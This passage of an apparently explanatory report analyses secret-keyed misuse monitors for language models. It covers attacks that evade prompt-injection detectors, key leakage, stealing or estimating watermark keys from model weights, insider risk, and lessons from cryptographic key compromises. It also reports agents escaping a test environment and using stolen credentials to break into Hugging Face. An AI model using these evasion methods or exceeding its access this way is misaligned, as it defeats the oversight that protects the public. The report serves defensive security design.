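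Known-answer detection is one such method. Before an assistant reads a document, the defender gives the document to a separate model with an instruction to repeat a random string and ignore everything else. If the document is harmless, the model repeats the string. If it contains hidden instructions, the model may follow those instead and omit the string, which alerts the defender. Data Sentinel strengthens the method by fine-tuning the separate model to be unusually likely to follow hidden instructions. Its developers reported that it missed almost no attacks.

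*How Not to Detect Prompt Injections with an LLM* (Choudhary, Anshumaan and colleagues, 2025) describes an attack that reduced the detection rate to as little as 1.5%, while its hidden instructions succeeded up to 88% of the time. The attack didn't require the models' weights or an automated search. A longer or more random key wouldn't have helped, because the model reads the key and the attacker's text together, so the attacker can try to influence what the model does with the key without knowing what it is. Choudhary and colleagues also found that DataSentinel's fine-tuning made the problem worse, since a model that readily follows hidden instructions is easier to manipulate.

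Nasr and colleagues tested 12 defences, including Data Sentinel, and got past Data Sentinel in every case. Their attacks had to fool the detector and make the assistant do a different task from the one the user had requested. The assistant did the attacker's task with over 80% accuracy, about as well as it would have with no defence.

They also tested MELON, which protects agents that can use tools such as email and file storage. MELON runs the agent twice, once normally and once with the user's request replaced by a harmless request to summarise the material that the tools returned. A summary doesn't require sending an email, so if the agent tries to send the same email in both runs, the instruction probably came from the material and not from the user. The method relies on the attacker not knowing about the substitute request.

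Attacks developed without knowledge of MELON succeeded 76% of the time, and attacks by someone who knew its design and implementation succeeded 95% of the time. On the measure used earlier for activation watermarking, MELON gave 0.40 bits of protection per attempt when its design and implementation were secret and 0.07 bits when they were known, so secrecy added about a third of a bit. The experiment doesn't separate the effect of hiding the substitute request from the effect of hiding the rest of the design.

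Activation watermarking avoids the particular flaw in known-answer detection. Its key never appears in the text the model reads, so an attacker's prompt can't refer to it or ask the model to do anything with it.

### Secrets that leak through harmless answers

In *Inadvertent Context Leakage in Language Models*, Fairoze, Mangaokar and colleagues (2026) tested whether a secret in a model's context is safe as long as the model never mentions it. They put a random number in the context of each of eight commercial models and told the model never to reveal it. The models refused all 160 direct requests. The researchers then made harmless requests and trained a small language model to infer the number from the replies.

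When the secret was a two-digit number, they recovered it every time from Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro. For four-digit numbers, the best recovery rate was 82%, on Opus. For eight-digit numbers, they recovered at most 41% of individual digits, on Gemini, compared with 10% for guessing.

The two-digit result is weaker evidence than the four-digit one. There are only 100 possible two-digit secrets, and the researchers drew 1,000 secrets for each test, so the small model had probably seen nearly every possible answer during training. That approach works on a two-digit secret but wouldn't work on a long one. In the four-digit test, most of the 10,000 possible numbers can't have appeared in training.

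The chance of recovering a whole secret falls quickly as the secret gets longer. If the errors on different digits are independent, someone who gets 41% of digits right will recover a whole eight-digit number at most 0.08% of the time. That is far more often than the one in 100 million expected from a random guess, but a 128-bit key written in decimal has up to 39 digits, and these experiments give no evidence that anyone could recover one.

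Fairoze and colleagues think the number leaks because the models try to protect it. A model told to keep a value private tends to avoid it even where it might have come up by chance, and its absence is detectable. Stronger warnings could make this worse. On Opus, replacing a brief instruction with a long, emphatic one raised the share of digits recovered from 5% to 64%. The two models that leaked least, Grok 4.1 Fast and GPT-5.4 nano, hardly avoided the number, and the researchers did no better than chance on them at four digits or more. But among the models that leaked substantially, those that avoided the number more didn't clearly leak more.

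The attacker must know the secret's length and be able to experiment beforehand on the same model with their own secrets. The headline figures are the best results across many kinds of request, and open-ended conversations leaked almost nothing.

A monitor's designer can avoid the problem by keeping the key out of the context and letting ordinary software do the comparison. When the monitor is a watermark, however, the provider fine-tunes the language model to follow the key, so the text that users see could still carry faint traces of it. The training penalty on changed predictions should keep these traces small, but it doesn't guarantee that they are too small to exploit.

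### Staying silent or acting on flags

If feedback gradually weakens a key, the provider could give none and flag conversations silently, as Aremu and colleagues assume. The attacker then can't run a binary search, because they never learn which half to keep.

Silence doesn't stop attacks that need no feedback, such as ordinary AutoDAN. The attacker still sees whether the model gave a useful answer. In Nasr and colleagues' red-teaming competition, which had over 500 participants, people broke every defence tested, even with limited information and feedback.

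The more serious objection is that a flag is useful only if somebody acts on it, and a monitor that flags a harmful answer without blocking it still lets the user see it. That may be acceptable for spam, but not for instructions on making a biological weapon.

A provider could reveal less about the key by blocking only some flagged responses, say half, chosen at random. When a response gets through, the attacker can't tell whether the monitor missed it or the provider let it pass. By a standard result in information theory, each outcome then carries at most 0.32 bits instead of 1, so the attacker needs about three times as many queries. But half of the harmful responses that the monitor catches would also reach users, and for dangerous requests, tripling the number of queries needed to find the key hardly justifies that.

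Delaying bans leaves misusers active for longer, but it is a better trade-off because each account leaks less about the key. If a user learns only whether the provider eventually closed their account, and nothing from the timing, each account yields at most one bit, however many requests the user sends. An attacker needs 23,800 bits to find the secret direction to within 1%, and so would need at least 23,800 accounts. That is about six times as many as when the provider blocks each flagged response and bans the account at the third flag.

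The provider can also use separate monitors for the two jobs. One blocks the most dangerous responses immediately, and the other, with an independent key, silently marks conversations for review. Users who probe the blocking monitor learn only about its key, so the silent monitor can still catch those who have learned to evade the blocking one. To keep the two from sharing blind spots, the provider would do better to train them on different data or use a different kind of monitor for each job.

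## Who holds the key: copies, theft and insiders

Instead of sending a provider tens of thousands of queries, an attacker can try to get the key from someone who already has it. A monitor uses its key every time it scores a response, so the provider can't keep the only copy locked away. Copies build up wherever the monitor is trained, tested or run.

### Where the copies are

In Aremu and colleagues' watermarking method, the provider needs the secret direction, w, to train the model, set the threshold and score responses. The table traces the key through these steps. Its last column is inferred from how the method works, and researchers have not tested it.

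| Place | What it holds | What a thief could do with it |
|---|---|---|
| Seed store | The seed, perhaps 32 bytes | Regenerate every direction that comes from it |
| Training job | The direction and saved versions of the partly trained model | Copy the direction, or estimate it from a saved model |
| Serving machines | The direction, the threshold and the fine-tuned model | Run an exact copy of the monitor |
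| Calibration records | Scores for harmless responses, perhaps with their activations | Calculate the direction, given enough of them |
| Backups | Older copies of any of the above | The same, even after the provider deletes the originals |
| The fine-tuned model | Weights trained to follow the direction | Estimate the direction |

A thief who gets only the seed doesn't have an exact copy of the monitor. They would have to fine-tune their own model towards the right direction, and it would differ a little from the provider's. It should still be a far better surrogate than one with a random key.

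Training can leave behind more copies of the key than the provider intends. If a provider tested dozens of settings with the key it meant to deploy, each leftover version of the model would be another copy to protect. The provider could avoid this by choosing its settings with throwaway keys and generating the real key just before the final run.

Calibration records can also reveal the key. A response's score is a weighted average of cosines, which equals the dot product of w (scaled to length 1) and a weighted average of the response's scaled activations. Each score stored with its activations therefore gives one linear equation in 3,584 unknowns, and 3,584 sufficiently different responses determine the direction exactly, apart from rounding. A calibration set of 1,000 responses is too small for this, but a busy service would soon log enough. The scores are of little use without the activations,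 so the provider should discard the activations or store them separately.

### Stealing the model also steals the monitor

A thief who copies the fine-tuned model probably doesn't need the seed. Training turned harmful activations towards w and harmless ones towards −w. The thief can run the model on some harmful and some harmless responses, average the activations in each group, and subtract the harmless average from the harmful one. The result should point roughly along w.

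In the earlier two-dimensional example, the harmful token had the activation (1, 3) after fine-tuning and the harmless one had (−2, −1). The difference is (3, 4), which points in the same direction as the key, (0.6, 0.8). The match would be less exact in a real model, because the difference would also include whatever separated harmful from harmless text before fine-tuning. If the base model is public, the thief can measure that part there and correct for it. They can find the right layer by trying all 28 and set a threshold using harmless text of their own.

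Aremu and colleagues don't test this attack, so the accuracy of the estimate is unknown. But the attack exploits the same separation between harmful and harmless responses that the monitor relies on, so a watermark that separates them more cleanly catches more misuse but is also easier to recover from stolen weights. Providers should therefore assume that anyone with a copy of the weights also has the key.

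How much a stolen key matters depends on whether the base model is public. If someone steals the weights of a private frontier model, the loss of the key is a minor concern by comparison, because the thief can run the model with no monitor at all. The key would still be valuable to a thief who wanted to sell the company's customers prompts that evade the monitor. If the base model is public, anyone can already download the original, so the key is most of what a thief gains by stealing the watermarked version.

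Storing a detached probe on a different machine from the language model adds little protection. A provider could do this because the probe leaves the model unchanged, and someone who copied the model wouldn't get the probe. But they could train a substitute probe on the stolen model, and attacks prepared that way worked well against ActProbe.

Keys are also much smaller than models, which undermines one of the main defences against theft. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, consider an attacker who controls a server and smuggles out the model's weights by hiding them in ordinary responses. Their defence recomputes responses on a separate, trusted machine and checks whether the model would have chosen those words. On a 30-billion-parameter model, it cut the information an attacker could hide to less than 0.5% of what was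 possible without it. For a one-terabyte model on a service that sends 1,000 gigabytes a day, they estimate the theft would take over 200 days instead of about one.

By then the company may have caught the thief or replaced the model. But 0.5% of 1,000 gigabytes is still 5 gigabytes a day. At that rate, a thief could send out a direction made of 3,584 two-byte numbers, about 7 kilobytes, in roughly an eighth of a second. An employee could copy the 32-byte seed onto a piece of paper.

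### Employees, contractors and AI agents

Engineers who train and serve the model need access to systems that contain the key, even if they never need to look at it. Safety staff need the monitor's scores to set thresholds and investigate failures. Contractors who review flagged conversations need neither the key nor the scores, but they see which conversations the monitor flagged. If an accomplice sent chosen requests, a contractor could learn the verdicts that silent flagging is supposed to hide.

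The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who have access to the key, even when each is very trustworthy. Suppose each person has an independent 0.1% chance per year of leaking it, deliberately or by accident. The chance of at least one leak in a year is then 2% with 20 people and 39% with 500. The 0.1% is invented, but the calculation shows why a provider should ask who needs the key and who needs only the results.

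AI agents now belong on the list too. IT Brief UK's *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (2026) reports that OpenAI's coding agents can access some internal systems and inspect the documentation and code behind the company's safeguards. Another model reviews the agents' actions and reasoning after each session and passes suspicious cases to people. This review should help catch an agent that keeps misbehaving, but it happens too late to stop an agent from copying a short key.

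Agents have already misused secrets of this kind. In July 2026, OpenAI revealed that some of its agents had escaped from a testing environment and used stolen credentials to break into Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. According to ABC News' *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), they were looking for information they needed for a task. Even an agent with no other interest in a monitor's key would have a reason to look for it if evading the monitor made its task easier.

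The same report describes a dispute over human insiders. In October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers and said they had "violated clear policies on handling sensitive information". The researchers say the company put corporate interests before safety. One of them, Tomek Korbak, says he was told he was dismissed for how he had communicated with METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. He says talking to METR was his job. This isn't a case of theft, and the public evidence doesn't settle who is right. But it shows that a company and its staff can disagree about what an outside evaluator may be told, which would be a serious problem if the information included a key.

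### What security standards say about insiders

The think tank RAND has proposed five security levels for protecting model weights. As Rinberg and colleagues summarise them, the first stops amateurs and the second stops most opportunistic professionals. The third adds protection against insiders and organised cybercriminals. The fourth should stop most standard operations by the leading state-level hacking organisations, and the fifth should plausibly stop most of their top-priority ones.

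A company can therefore have reasonable protection against outside hackers without claiming to stop its own staff. Even a company that addresses insider risk may exclude the hardest cases. When Anthropic revised its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, it left sophisticated insiders, and insiders whom a state has recruited or coerced, outside the scope of the security standard it was about to apply to its strongest model. That may be a sensible limit for a standard that a company has to meet right away. But a monitor whose security depends on a secret key needs protection from these people, since an engineer with broad access is best placed to take the key unnoticed.

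RAND's 2024 report, *Securing AI Model Weights*, recommends keeping all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems, giving fewer people access, and running programmes to detect insider threats. This advice suits keys too, but keeping copies on only a few systems is hard when every serving machine needs one.

### Letting evaluators test the monitor

Outsiders have little reason to believe a provider's claims about its monitor unless someone independent has tested it. The most demanding test is a white-box attack, which requires giving the tester the key, so every thorough test would increase the number of people who could leak it.

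AI companies have recently begun giving independent evaluators much more internal access. Anthropic said in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that it had started giving a METR team employee-like access. It said it can't publish everything relevant to its safety work, partly because some of it could help malicious actors, so it shows evaluators the evidence and they publish their conclusions. Dmytro Syzov (2026), writing for the Ukrainian news site InternetUA, reports that the six METR researchers have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's risk teams. Anthropic can't veto their reports but can require redactions in narrow categories.

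OpenAI's programme is more limited. *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (OpenAI, November 2026) announces agreements with four organisations and provides for a secure on-site environment. OpenAI says assessors will receive some of the resources its researchers use, including model checkpoints (saved versions of a model), source code and monitoring systems, depending on what each assessment needs (quoted in Mowshowitz, *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026). One of the four organisations, Apollo Research, will have six people inside the company for four months under "scoped rules of access" (Apollo Research, *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations*, 2026).

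Critics want more access than the pilot gives. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) describes the pilot as much more restrictive than the "employee level" access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised. Someone concerned only with protecting a key would prefer the restrictions. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) acknowledges that no standards yet exist for what embedded evaluators should be able to see.

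These programmes mostly examine the models' own behaviour and the safeguards around it, not monitors for customer misuse, but a keyed monitor would create the same conflict. If the monitor were a watermark, even a checkpoint would probably reveal the key. Letting an evaluator send prompts to a checkpoint is very different from letting them copy its weights or read its activations. For one planned assessment of OpenAI's training, METR will be able to sample from checkpoints, which OpenAI can allow without handing over the weights.

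Evaluators are also targets. METR (2026) reported in *Update on Security at METR* that in March 2026 attackers stole one of its API keys, a credential for using public AI models, and ran up a substantial bill. In May, attackers probed its public systems and tried to reach internal data through a connection METR had exposed by mistake. They failed, and METR believes nobody obtained sensitive information in either incident, but it considered both near-misses. If evaluators work only on the provider's laptops and premises, the monitor's secret key at least doesn't end up on a second organisation's systems.

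Most of the testing doesn't require the real key. The provider can draw new keys the same way it drew the real one, train a test monitor with each, and give evaluators complete access to these monitors. The evaluators can run white-box attacks on them, measure how well the attacks transfer from one monitor to another, and publish everything, including the keys. This tests the method well but doesn't show whether the real key happens to be weak.

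Evaluators could check the real key by giving the provider 200 attacks that produce harmful responses. The provider would run them and report only how many the monitor missed. That total would reveal at most log₂ 201, or about 7.7 bits, about the key, while seeing all 200 verdicts could reveal up to 200 bits. Finding the secret direction to within 1% takes about 23,800 bits, so it would require more than 3,000 such tests. However, evaluators would have to trust the provider's count unless one of them watched the test on the provider's premises.

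Evaluators of a keyed monitor could publish an evasion rate, but not the prompts that evaded the deployed key. An attacker would find those prompts more convenient than the key itself, since they work without any further effort. METR faced a similar restriction in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). It could share its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

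### Hardware modules, logs and separate keys

A hardware security module is a tamper-resistant device that stores a key and performs calculations with it internally, so staff can use the key without being able to copy it. This works well for signing documents, which takes one short calculation each time. But the graphics cards that train a watermarked model need the watermark's key, w, at every step, and a small security device couldn't keep up with them.

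Scoring whole responses is more practical than scoring each token. Sending every token's activations to the module would take about 7 kilobytes per token, or 7 gigabytes per second for a service that produces a million tokens a second. But because the score is linear, the serving machine can average the scaled activations first and send one list of 3,584 numbers per response. The provider then gets the verdict only when the response ends, unless the machine also sends partial averages.

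An intruder on the serving machine could still query the module. If it returns exact scores, the intruder can send a list with a 1 in the first position and 0 everywhere else, and learn the first number of the scaled key from the score. Another 3,583 queries give the rest. If the module returns only verdicts, the intruder needs about 23,800 queries, but a busy service might make that many in minutes anyway. The module prevents quick copying, but the provider also has to look for queries that no real response would produce.

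Access logs record who read the key and when. They discourage careless or opportunistic employees and help investigators, but they can't make a stolen key secret again. They are also hard to interpret if hundreds of serving machines read the key every time they restart. Logs are most useful when people almost never have a legitimate reason to read the key, because then even one access by a person is suspicious.

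A provider can also limit what each member of staff learns from the key store by using a separate key for each policy. Someone who works on spam could then have the spam key without learning the one for biological weapons. The seeds have to be independent, because a single master seed would reveal all the directions. Separate keys do much less against theft of the model. If the provider trains all the directions into one model, as Aremu and colleagues did with their 20 fictional people, a thief who takes the weights can try to estimate every one of them.

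### Splitting a linear key between two servers

A monitor that only multiplies activations by a secret direction and adds up the results has a useful property. The provider can split the direction into two parts,

w = w₁ + w₂

and give each part to a different server. For an activation h, one server computes h · w₁ and the other computes h · w₂. Adding the results gives

h · w₁ + h · w₂ = h · w

so the monitor gets the right score although neither server has the whole key.

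In the earlier example, the key was w = (0.6, 0.8) and the harmful activation was h = (1, 3). If the provider picks w₁ = (2.1, −0.5), then w₂ is (−1.5, 1.3). The first server computes 2.1 − 1.5 = 0.6, and the second computes −1.5 + 3.9 = 2.4. The total is 3, and dividing by the lengths of h and w gives a cosine of 0.95, as before.

The provider has to choose w₁ carefully. If it draws w₁ from the same bell curve as w, then w₂ = w − w₁ is equal parts key and noise. In thousands of dimensions, w₂ would lie about 45° from w, while a random guess would lie about 90° away, so the second server would have a substantial part of the secret.

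Cryptographers avoid this by using whole numbers and keeping only the remainder after division by a fixed number. Suppose the fixed number is 101 and the provider multiplies the key by 10 to get (6, 8). It picks each entry of w₁ at random from 0 to 100, say (73, 40). Subtracting w₁ from (6, 8) and taking remainders gives w₂ = (34, 69). For h = (1, 3), the first server gets 193, which leaves a remainder of 92, and the second gets 241, which leaves 39. These add up to 131, which leaves 30, and dividing by 10 gives 3 again. Each part on its own is completely random, so it reveals nothing about the key, even to someone with unlimited computing power. A real system would need a much larger number than 101, so that the true total can always be recovered from its remainder.

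Splitting the key between two servers forces a thief to break into both, or two insiders to cooperate, provided that no administrator controls both servers. Anyone who sees the activations and the exact combined scores can still collect 3,584 equations and solve for w, so the machine that adds the two results should release only a verdict. The method also doesn't extend easily to guard models, because their calculations aren't linear.

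For activation watermarking, the bigger weakness is that ordinary training needs the whole key in one place, and a thief could probably estimate the key from the fine-tuned model's weights. Splitting the key, w, therefore protects it only from people who can reach the scoring servers but not the model. A detached probe can be split more effectively because its weights needn't be stored with the model. But an attacker who has the model can train a similar probe without stealing either part of the original.

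## How cryptographic practice handles a compromised key

Tight control makes key theft less likely, but organisations that depend on cryptography still assume that some keys will be compromised, and they plan their response in advance. Much of the standard advice comes from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). *Recommendation for Key Management* (Barker and Barker, 2025) is a draft of the latest revision of its guidance. According to Encryption Consulting, a firm that advises on key management, the 2020 version remains the standard until NIST finalises the draft.

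### The states of a key

In the draft, a key moves through up to five states, and the owner records each move.

| State | Meaning | Permitted use |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-activation | The owner has generated the key but not authorised its use | Confirming that the right parties have it |
| Active | The key is in normal use | Protecting new information and reading or checking old information |
| Suspended | The owner has paused the key, perhaps to investigate a possible theft | Sometimes reading or checking old information |
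| Compromised | Someone unauthorised has the key, or may have it | Reading or checking old information, under tight control |
| Destroyed | The owner has erased the key | None |

An owner who only suspects that a key has been compromised can suspend it during an investigation, which may avoid an expensive replacement. If the suspicion proves correct, the owner has to revoke the key, which means telling everyone who relies on it to stop trusting it.

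A compromised key can still have some value. In an example from Barker and Barker, a signed message arrives on day 1 and someone steals the signing key on day 15. A recipient who has kept the message safe since day 1 can still trust the signature, because the message arrived before the thief had the key.

### How long a key should last

A cryptoperiod is how long an organisation authorises a key's use. For a key that signs documents, Barker and Barker suggest a maximum of about one to three years. For a key that computes message authentication codes, they recommend making new codes for no more than two years. A key that encrypts large volumes of traffic should last only a day or a week.

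These figures mostly reflect how well organisations control access to their keys, rather than how long it takes to break a cipher. The longer a key is in use, the more likely someone is to get hold of it. If a thief takes a key at a random moment and nobody notices, the thief can use it for half the cryptoperiod on average, which is six months for a one-year key and about 15 days for a one-month key.

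Reasons for a shorter period are many copies of the key, many machines sharing it, high staff turnover and capable enemies. The main reason for a longer one is that changing keys can go wrong. If people install keys by hand, frequent changes may expose the keys more often than they protect them, and a mistake can shut down the service. Barker and Barker also acknowledge that replacing keys is sometimes "painfully" expensive, such as when an organisation must decrypt and re-encrypt a huge database.

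### One purpose per key

Key separation means using each key for only one purpose. This limits the damage from a theft and avoids the risk that two uses of the same key weaken each other. Different uses may also need different cryptoperiods. Suppose a company uses one private key both to sign documents and to decrypt stored files. It should destroy a signing key as soon as its cryptoperiod ends, so that nobody can steal it and forge signatures. But it must keep a decryption key as long as it needs the files, which could be decades.

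The same reasoning favours giving each customer or group a separate key. AI providers appear not to have done this for the encrypted blocks of model reasoning they send to users. *Stealing AI Reasoning Traces* (Schneier, 2026) describes research that found a provider's blocks were interchangeable across sessions, users and models.

### A plan for recovery

An organisation that starts planning only after a key is stolen will lose time working out who is in charge. Barker and Barker therefore want a written, easy-to-find compromise-recovery plan. It should say who to notify, who will carry out the recovery and how to get a new key. It should also include an inventory of every key and its location, arrangements for training staff, and a way to check that every affected key is replaced.

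The plan also has to cover the damage already done. Staff may need to inspect equipment, work out what information the thief could have read, and identify signatures they can no longer trust. If many people share the key, the organisation should tell only those affected, to avoid encouraging others to exploit the theft.

The response to a stolen key starts only when somebody suspects the theft. Barker and Barker call an undetected compromise the worst kind and recommend designing systems so that the theft of any one key exposes as little as possible.

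### Forward secrecy and post-compromise security

Some systems limit the damage even when nobody notices the theft. A system has forward secrecy if stealing today's key doesn't expose yesterday's messages. Suppose Alice and Bob share a secret key and change it every night:

1. On Monday, they encrypt their messages with key k₁.
2. That night, each of them puts k₁ through a one-way function, which is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. The result is Tuesday's key, k₂. They then erase k₁.
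3. They do the same on Tuesday night to get k₃.
4. On Wednesday, a thief copies k₃ from Bob's phone.

The thief can read Wednesday's messages but can't work backwards to k₂ or k₁, so the messages from Monday and Tuesday stay secret even if the thief recorded them in encrypted form. But the thief can work forwards as easily as Alice and Bob can, and will have every key from then on.

Post-compromise security means that the system recovers after a theft. To get it, Alice and Bob have to add randomness that the thief doesn't know. They can do this in public with a method called Diffie–Hellman key exchange, shown here with very small numbers:

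1. Everyone, including the thief, knows the numbers 5 and 23.
2. Alice secretly picks 7. She divides 5⁷ by 23 and sends Bob the remainder, 17.
3. Bob secretly picks 3. He divides 5³ by 23 and sends Alice the remainder, 10.
4. Alice divides 10⁷ by 23 and gets a remainder of 14. Bob divides 17³ by 23 and also gets 14.
5. They put k₃ and 14 through the one-way function together to get k₄, then erase everything else.

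The thief has k₃ and has seen 17 and 10, but needs Alice's 7 or Bob's 3 to calculate 14. Anyone could find numbers this small by trial and error, but real systems use numbers so large that no ordinary computer could do it. Thursday's messages are therefore secret again, even though Alice and Bob never knew about the theft.

This works only if the thief has lost access to Bob's phone and merely listens to the exchange. A thief who can intercept the messages and substitute other numbers can stay in the conversation. The messaging app Signal combines both techniques, so it changes its users' keys constantly and automatically.

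### The SecurID seeds, 2011

The security company RSA sold SecurID tokens, small devices that display a new login code about once a minute. Users typed in the code along with a PIN. Each device calculated its codes from the time and a secret seed, and a server checked them using its own copy of the seed. The security firm Sophos explained that exposing the algorithm would probably do little harm, but that someone with a seed might be able to duplicate a device's codes. SecurID therefore followed Kerckhoffs's principle much as a keyed monitor does.

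On March 17, 2011, RSA disclosed that attackers had taken information about SecurID. RSA said they got in through a phishing email with an infected spreadsheet attached. In *Written Testimony* to a committee of the US Congress, RSA's chairman, Coviello (2011), said the company had discovered the attack while it was still in progress.

RSA didn't say publicly that the attackers had the seeds. It said in its first statement, quoted in Security Magazine's *EMC's Antihacking Division Is Hacked*, that it was "confident" the stolen information wouldn't allow a successful direct attack on customers, though it might help in a broader one. This may have been technically right, since a thief with a seed would still need the user's PIN and would have to know whose device used that seed. But customers had to judge the danger without knowing what had been stolen.

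Eleven weeks later, on June 2, RSA confirmed that someone had used the stolen information in an attempted attack on Lockheed Martin, a large US defence contractor. RSA offered new devices only to certain customers, according to ITPro's *RSA offers token replacement after Lockheed attacks* (2011). Coviello then said RSA was ready to replace the devices for "virtually every customer", as quoted in eWeek's *RSA Will Replace SecurID Tokens in Response to Lockheed Martin Attack*, which reported that about 40 million were in use. Each device came with its seed built in, so changing the key meant shipping new hardware.

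The bill was $66 million, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *EMC spends $66 million to clean up RSA SecureID*, and covered the investigation, stronger security and help for customers. StorageNewsletter's *EMC* (2012) reports that EMC had set aside more than it needed and expected to add about $18 million to that year's profit by releasing the excess. The original $66 million is less than $2 per device, not counting what customers spent themselves. Coviello testified that October that he knew of only one attack that had used the stolen information, and that the target had reported that it failed.

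### Microsoft's signing key, 2023

The secret in the second case was a single key that Microsoft should have retired years earlier. *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), by the US government's Cyber Safety Review Board, gives the fullest account. In May and June 2023, a group that investigators link to the Chinese government used the key to read email belonging to 22 organisations and more than 500 individuals, including the US commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China. The group downloaded about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

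When someone logs in to a Microsoft account, the company issues a digital pass signed with a secret key, and its email servers check the signature. The group had obtained a signing key that Microsoft created in 2016, so it could make its own passes. Microsoft intended this key only for consumer accounts and had a separate one for companies and governments, but a flaw in the checking software made it accept either key for those organizations' accounts.

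Microsoft had planned to retire the key in March 2021. At the time, it replaced consumer signing keys infrequently and by hand, and it stopped replacing them after a major outage linked to this process. It had automated replacement for business accounts but not for consumer accounts, and no alert warned staff when a key was getting old. The 2016 key was therefore still valid at about seven years old, more than twice the longest period NIST suggests for a signing key.

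The Cyber Safety Review Board concluded that the stolen key would no longer have been valid in 2023 if Microsoft had kept changing its keys by hand, finished automating the changes, or set up alerts for old keys. The Board recommends replacing keys automatically and often, such as every month. Doing so would have made the stolen key useless long before 2023, even though nobody knew about the theft.

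The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. It had paid extra for detailed logs and had written its own rule to flag unusual access to mailboxes. The rule raised an alert in mid-June, and the department contacted Microsoft on June 16. Microsoft invalidated the key on June 24. The group almost immediately began phishing to get back into the same mailboxes, which suggested that the forged passes no longer worked.

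Invalidating the key also helped the investigators. Microsoft's own systems no longer signed anything with it, so any pass with its signature had to be forged. Microsoft could search its logs for these passes and work out whose accounts the group had opened.

Microsoft never found out how the group got the key. Its staff investigated 46 theories, including that an insider stole the key when it was created and that an adversary had a quantum computer. In September 2023, Microsoft said the key had probably leaked in a file saved when a system crashed. It soon realised it had no evidence that any such file contained the key, but it did not correct the statement publicly until March 2024. The Board wants cloud companies to log all access to such keys and keep the logs for at least two years after a key expires.

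### What carries over to a misuse monitor

A provider can write a recovery plan for a monitor's key and keep an inventory of the copies, just as it would for any other key. It can also generate a key and test the resulting monitor before activating it. Suspending the key is riskier for a monitor, though. If Microsoft suspends a signing key, some people can't log in, which is inconvenient but safe. If an AI company suspends its monitor and continues to serve the model, nothing checks for misuse. The company would usually do better to leave the compromised monitor running until a new one is ready, because the old one still catches people who don't have the key.

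A spare monitor with its own key would shorten the wait. Barker and Barker mention such contingency keys but warn that a thief might take the spare along with the key in use, so the provider should store the spare somewhere else.

Key separation works less well for monitors than for ciphers. Someone who steals one of two independent cipher keys learns nothing about the other. But in Aremu and colleagues' tests, attacks prepared against one activation watermark also evaded a different one 37% of the time. A provider that used a different key for each group of customers would therefore limit what a thief gained, but wouldn't confine the damage to one group.

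Cryptoperiods make sense for monitors too, especially for those that block responses and so give attackers feedback. Under the idealised formula, an attacker needs about 11,900 yes-or-no answers to get within 6° of a secret direction. If a group collects 500 useful answers a day, monthly key changes let it collect 15,000, enough to build a very good surrogate, while weekly changes limit it to 3,500, too few to come that close. By this reasoning, the monthly schedule that the Board suggests for signing keys would be too slow for monitors. Another reason to change a monitor's key often is the number of machines that need a copy, but each new key means training the model again.

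A monitor needs no special technique for forward secrecy. Stealing its key doesn't expose old conversations, because the key doesn't encrypt them, and it doesn't help anyone evade checks the monitor has already made. The thief might learn which of their own past requests the monitor silently flagged, but that is much less harmful than exposing the conversations themselves.

Post-compromise security is much harder to achieve. Alice and Bob recovered by exchanging two numbers, but a provider has to install a new monitor. The provider must draw the new seed independently, because if it calculated the seed from the old one, the thief could calculate every later key, as in the first version of Alice and Bob's system. Even then, the recovery is incomplete if the stolen key helped an attacker build a collection of working prompts and 37% of them also evade the new monitor.

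### Finding out afterwards

The biggest difference is that forging a pass leaves evidence that evading a monitor does not. Each forged Microsoft pass carried the signature of a particular key, and the group had to present the pass to Microsoft's servers to get in. Once investigators knew which key to look for, they could trace the group's earlier activity. A harmful response that evades a monitor carries no such mark. It gets a low score, like nearly all harmless responses, so the monitor doesn't flag it for investigation.

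Outsiders are also less likely to report the problem. The State Department noticed strange activity in its own mailboxes and had good reason to report it, but a person who gets a harmful answer from a model has no reason to complain. If that person uses the answer to break into a company's network, the company may discover the break-in without learning that a language model helped or that the model's monitor missed the request.

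Revoking a key also does less for a monitor. When Microsoft invalidated one key, all the forged passes stopped working, and the group needed them to keep reading new email. But someone who has already obtained instructions for an attack may never need the model again, so revoking the monitor's key may not stop them.

If the provider has kept past conversations, it can still look for evasions by running them through a monitor with a new key. Suppose it handles 100,000 conversations a day and suspects that someone has had the old key for 30 days, and that in that time the thief got 100 harmful responses past the monitor. If 37% of those responses also evade the new monitor, it will flag the other 63. At a false-positive rate of 1%, it will also flag about 30,000 of the 3 million harmless conversations, so only about 1 flag in 480 will be for one of the thief's conversations. Grouping the flags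 by account would make the search easier if the thief had used only a few accounts.

Changing the key can also expose an attacker who doesn't know it has changed. The attacker's prompts, prepared for the old key, will start to trigger flags, and several flags on an account that never had any before would be a good reason to suspect a leak. The provider should therefore change keys without announcing it and compare each account's flags before and after.

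## What it costs to replace a monitor's key

How often a provider can change its monitor's key depends on how much work each change takes. Carlini and colleagues want a secret to be easy to replace, and for a monitor nearly all the work is in installing the new key rather than generating it.

### Rotating a watermark

For activation watermarking, a rotation has six steps:

1. Draw a new seed, independent of the old one, and generate a new direction from it.
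2. Fine-tune a fresh copy of the original model towards the new direction. The copy in use is a poor starting point because it has already learned to follow the old direction.
3. Score harmless responses with the new model and set a new threshold.
4. Repeat the capability tests, and check that the model still refuses what it should.
5. Attack the new monitor, in case this key happens to be a weak one.
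6. Install the new model on every serving machine, move users over to it, and delete the old key and model.

The first three steps come from Aremu and colleagues. The others are steps a careful company would take before releasing any model with changed weights.

Fine-tuning the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model took about 4 hours on one Nvidia RTX A6000 graphics card. Generating and evaluating the prompts took another half hour, and the adaptive attack took 14 hours. Testing the key against a single adaptive attack therefore took more than three times as long as training the model to use it.

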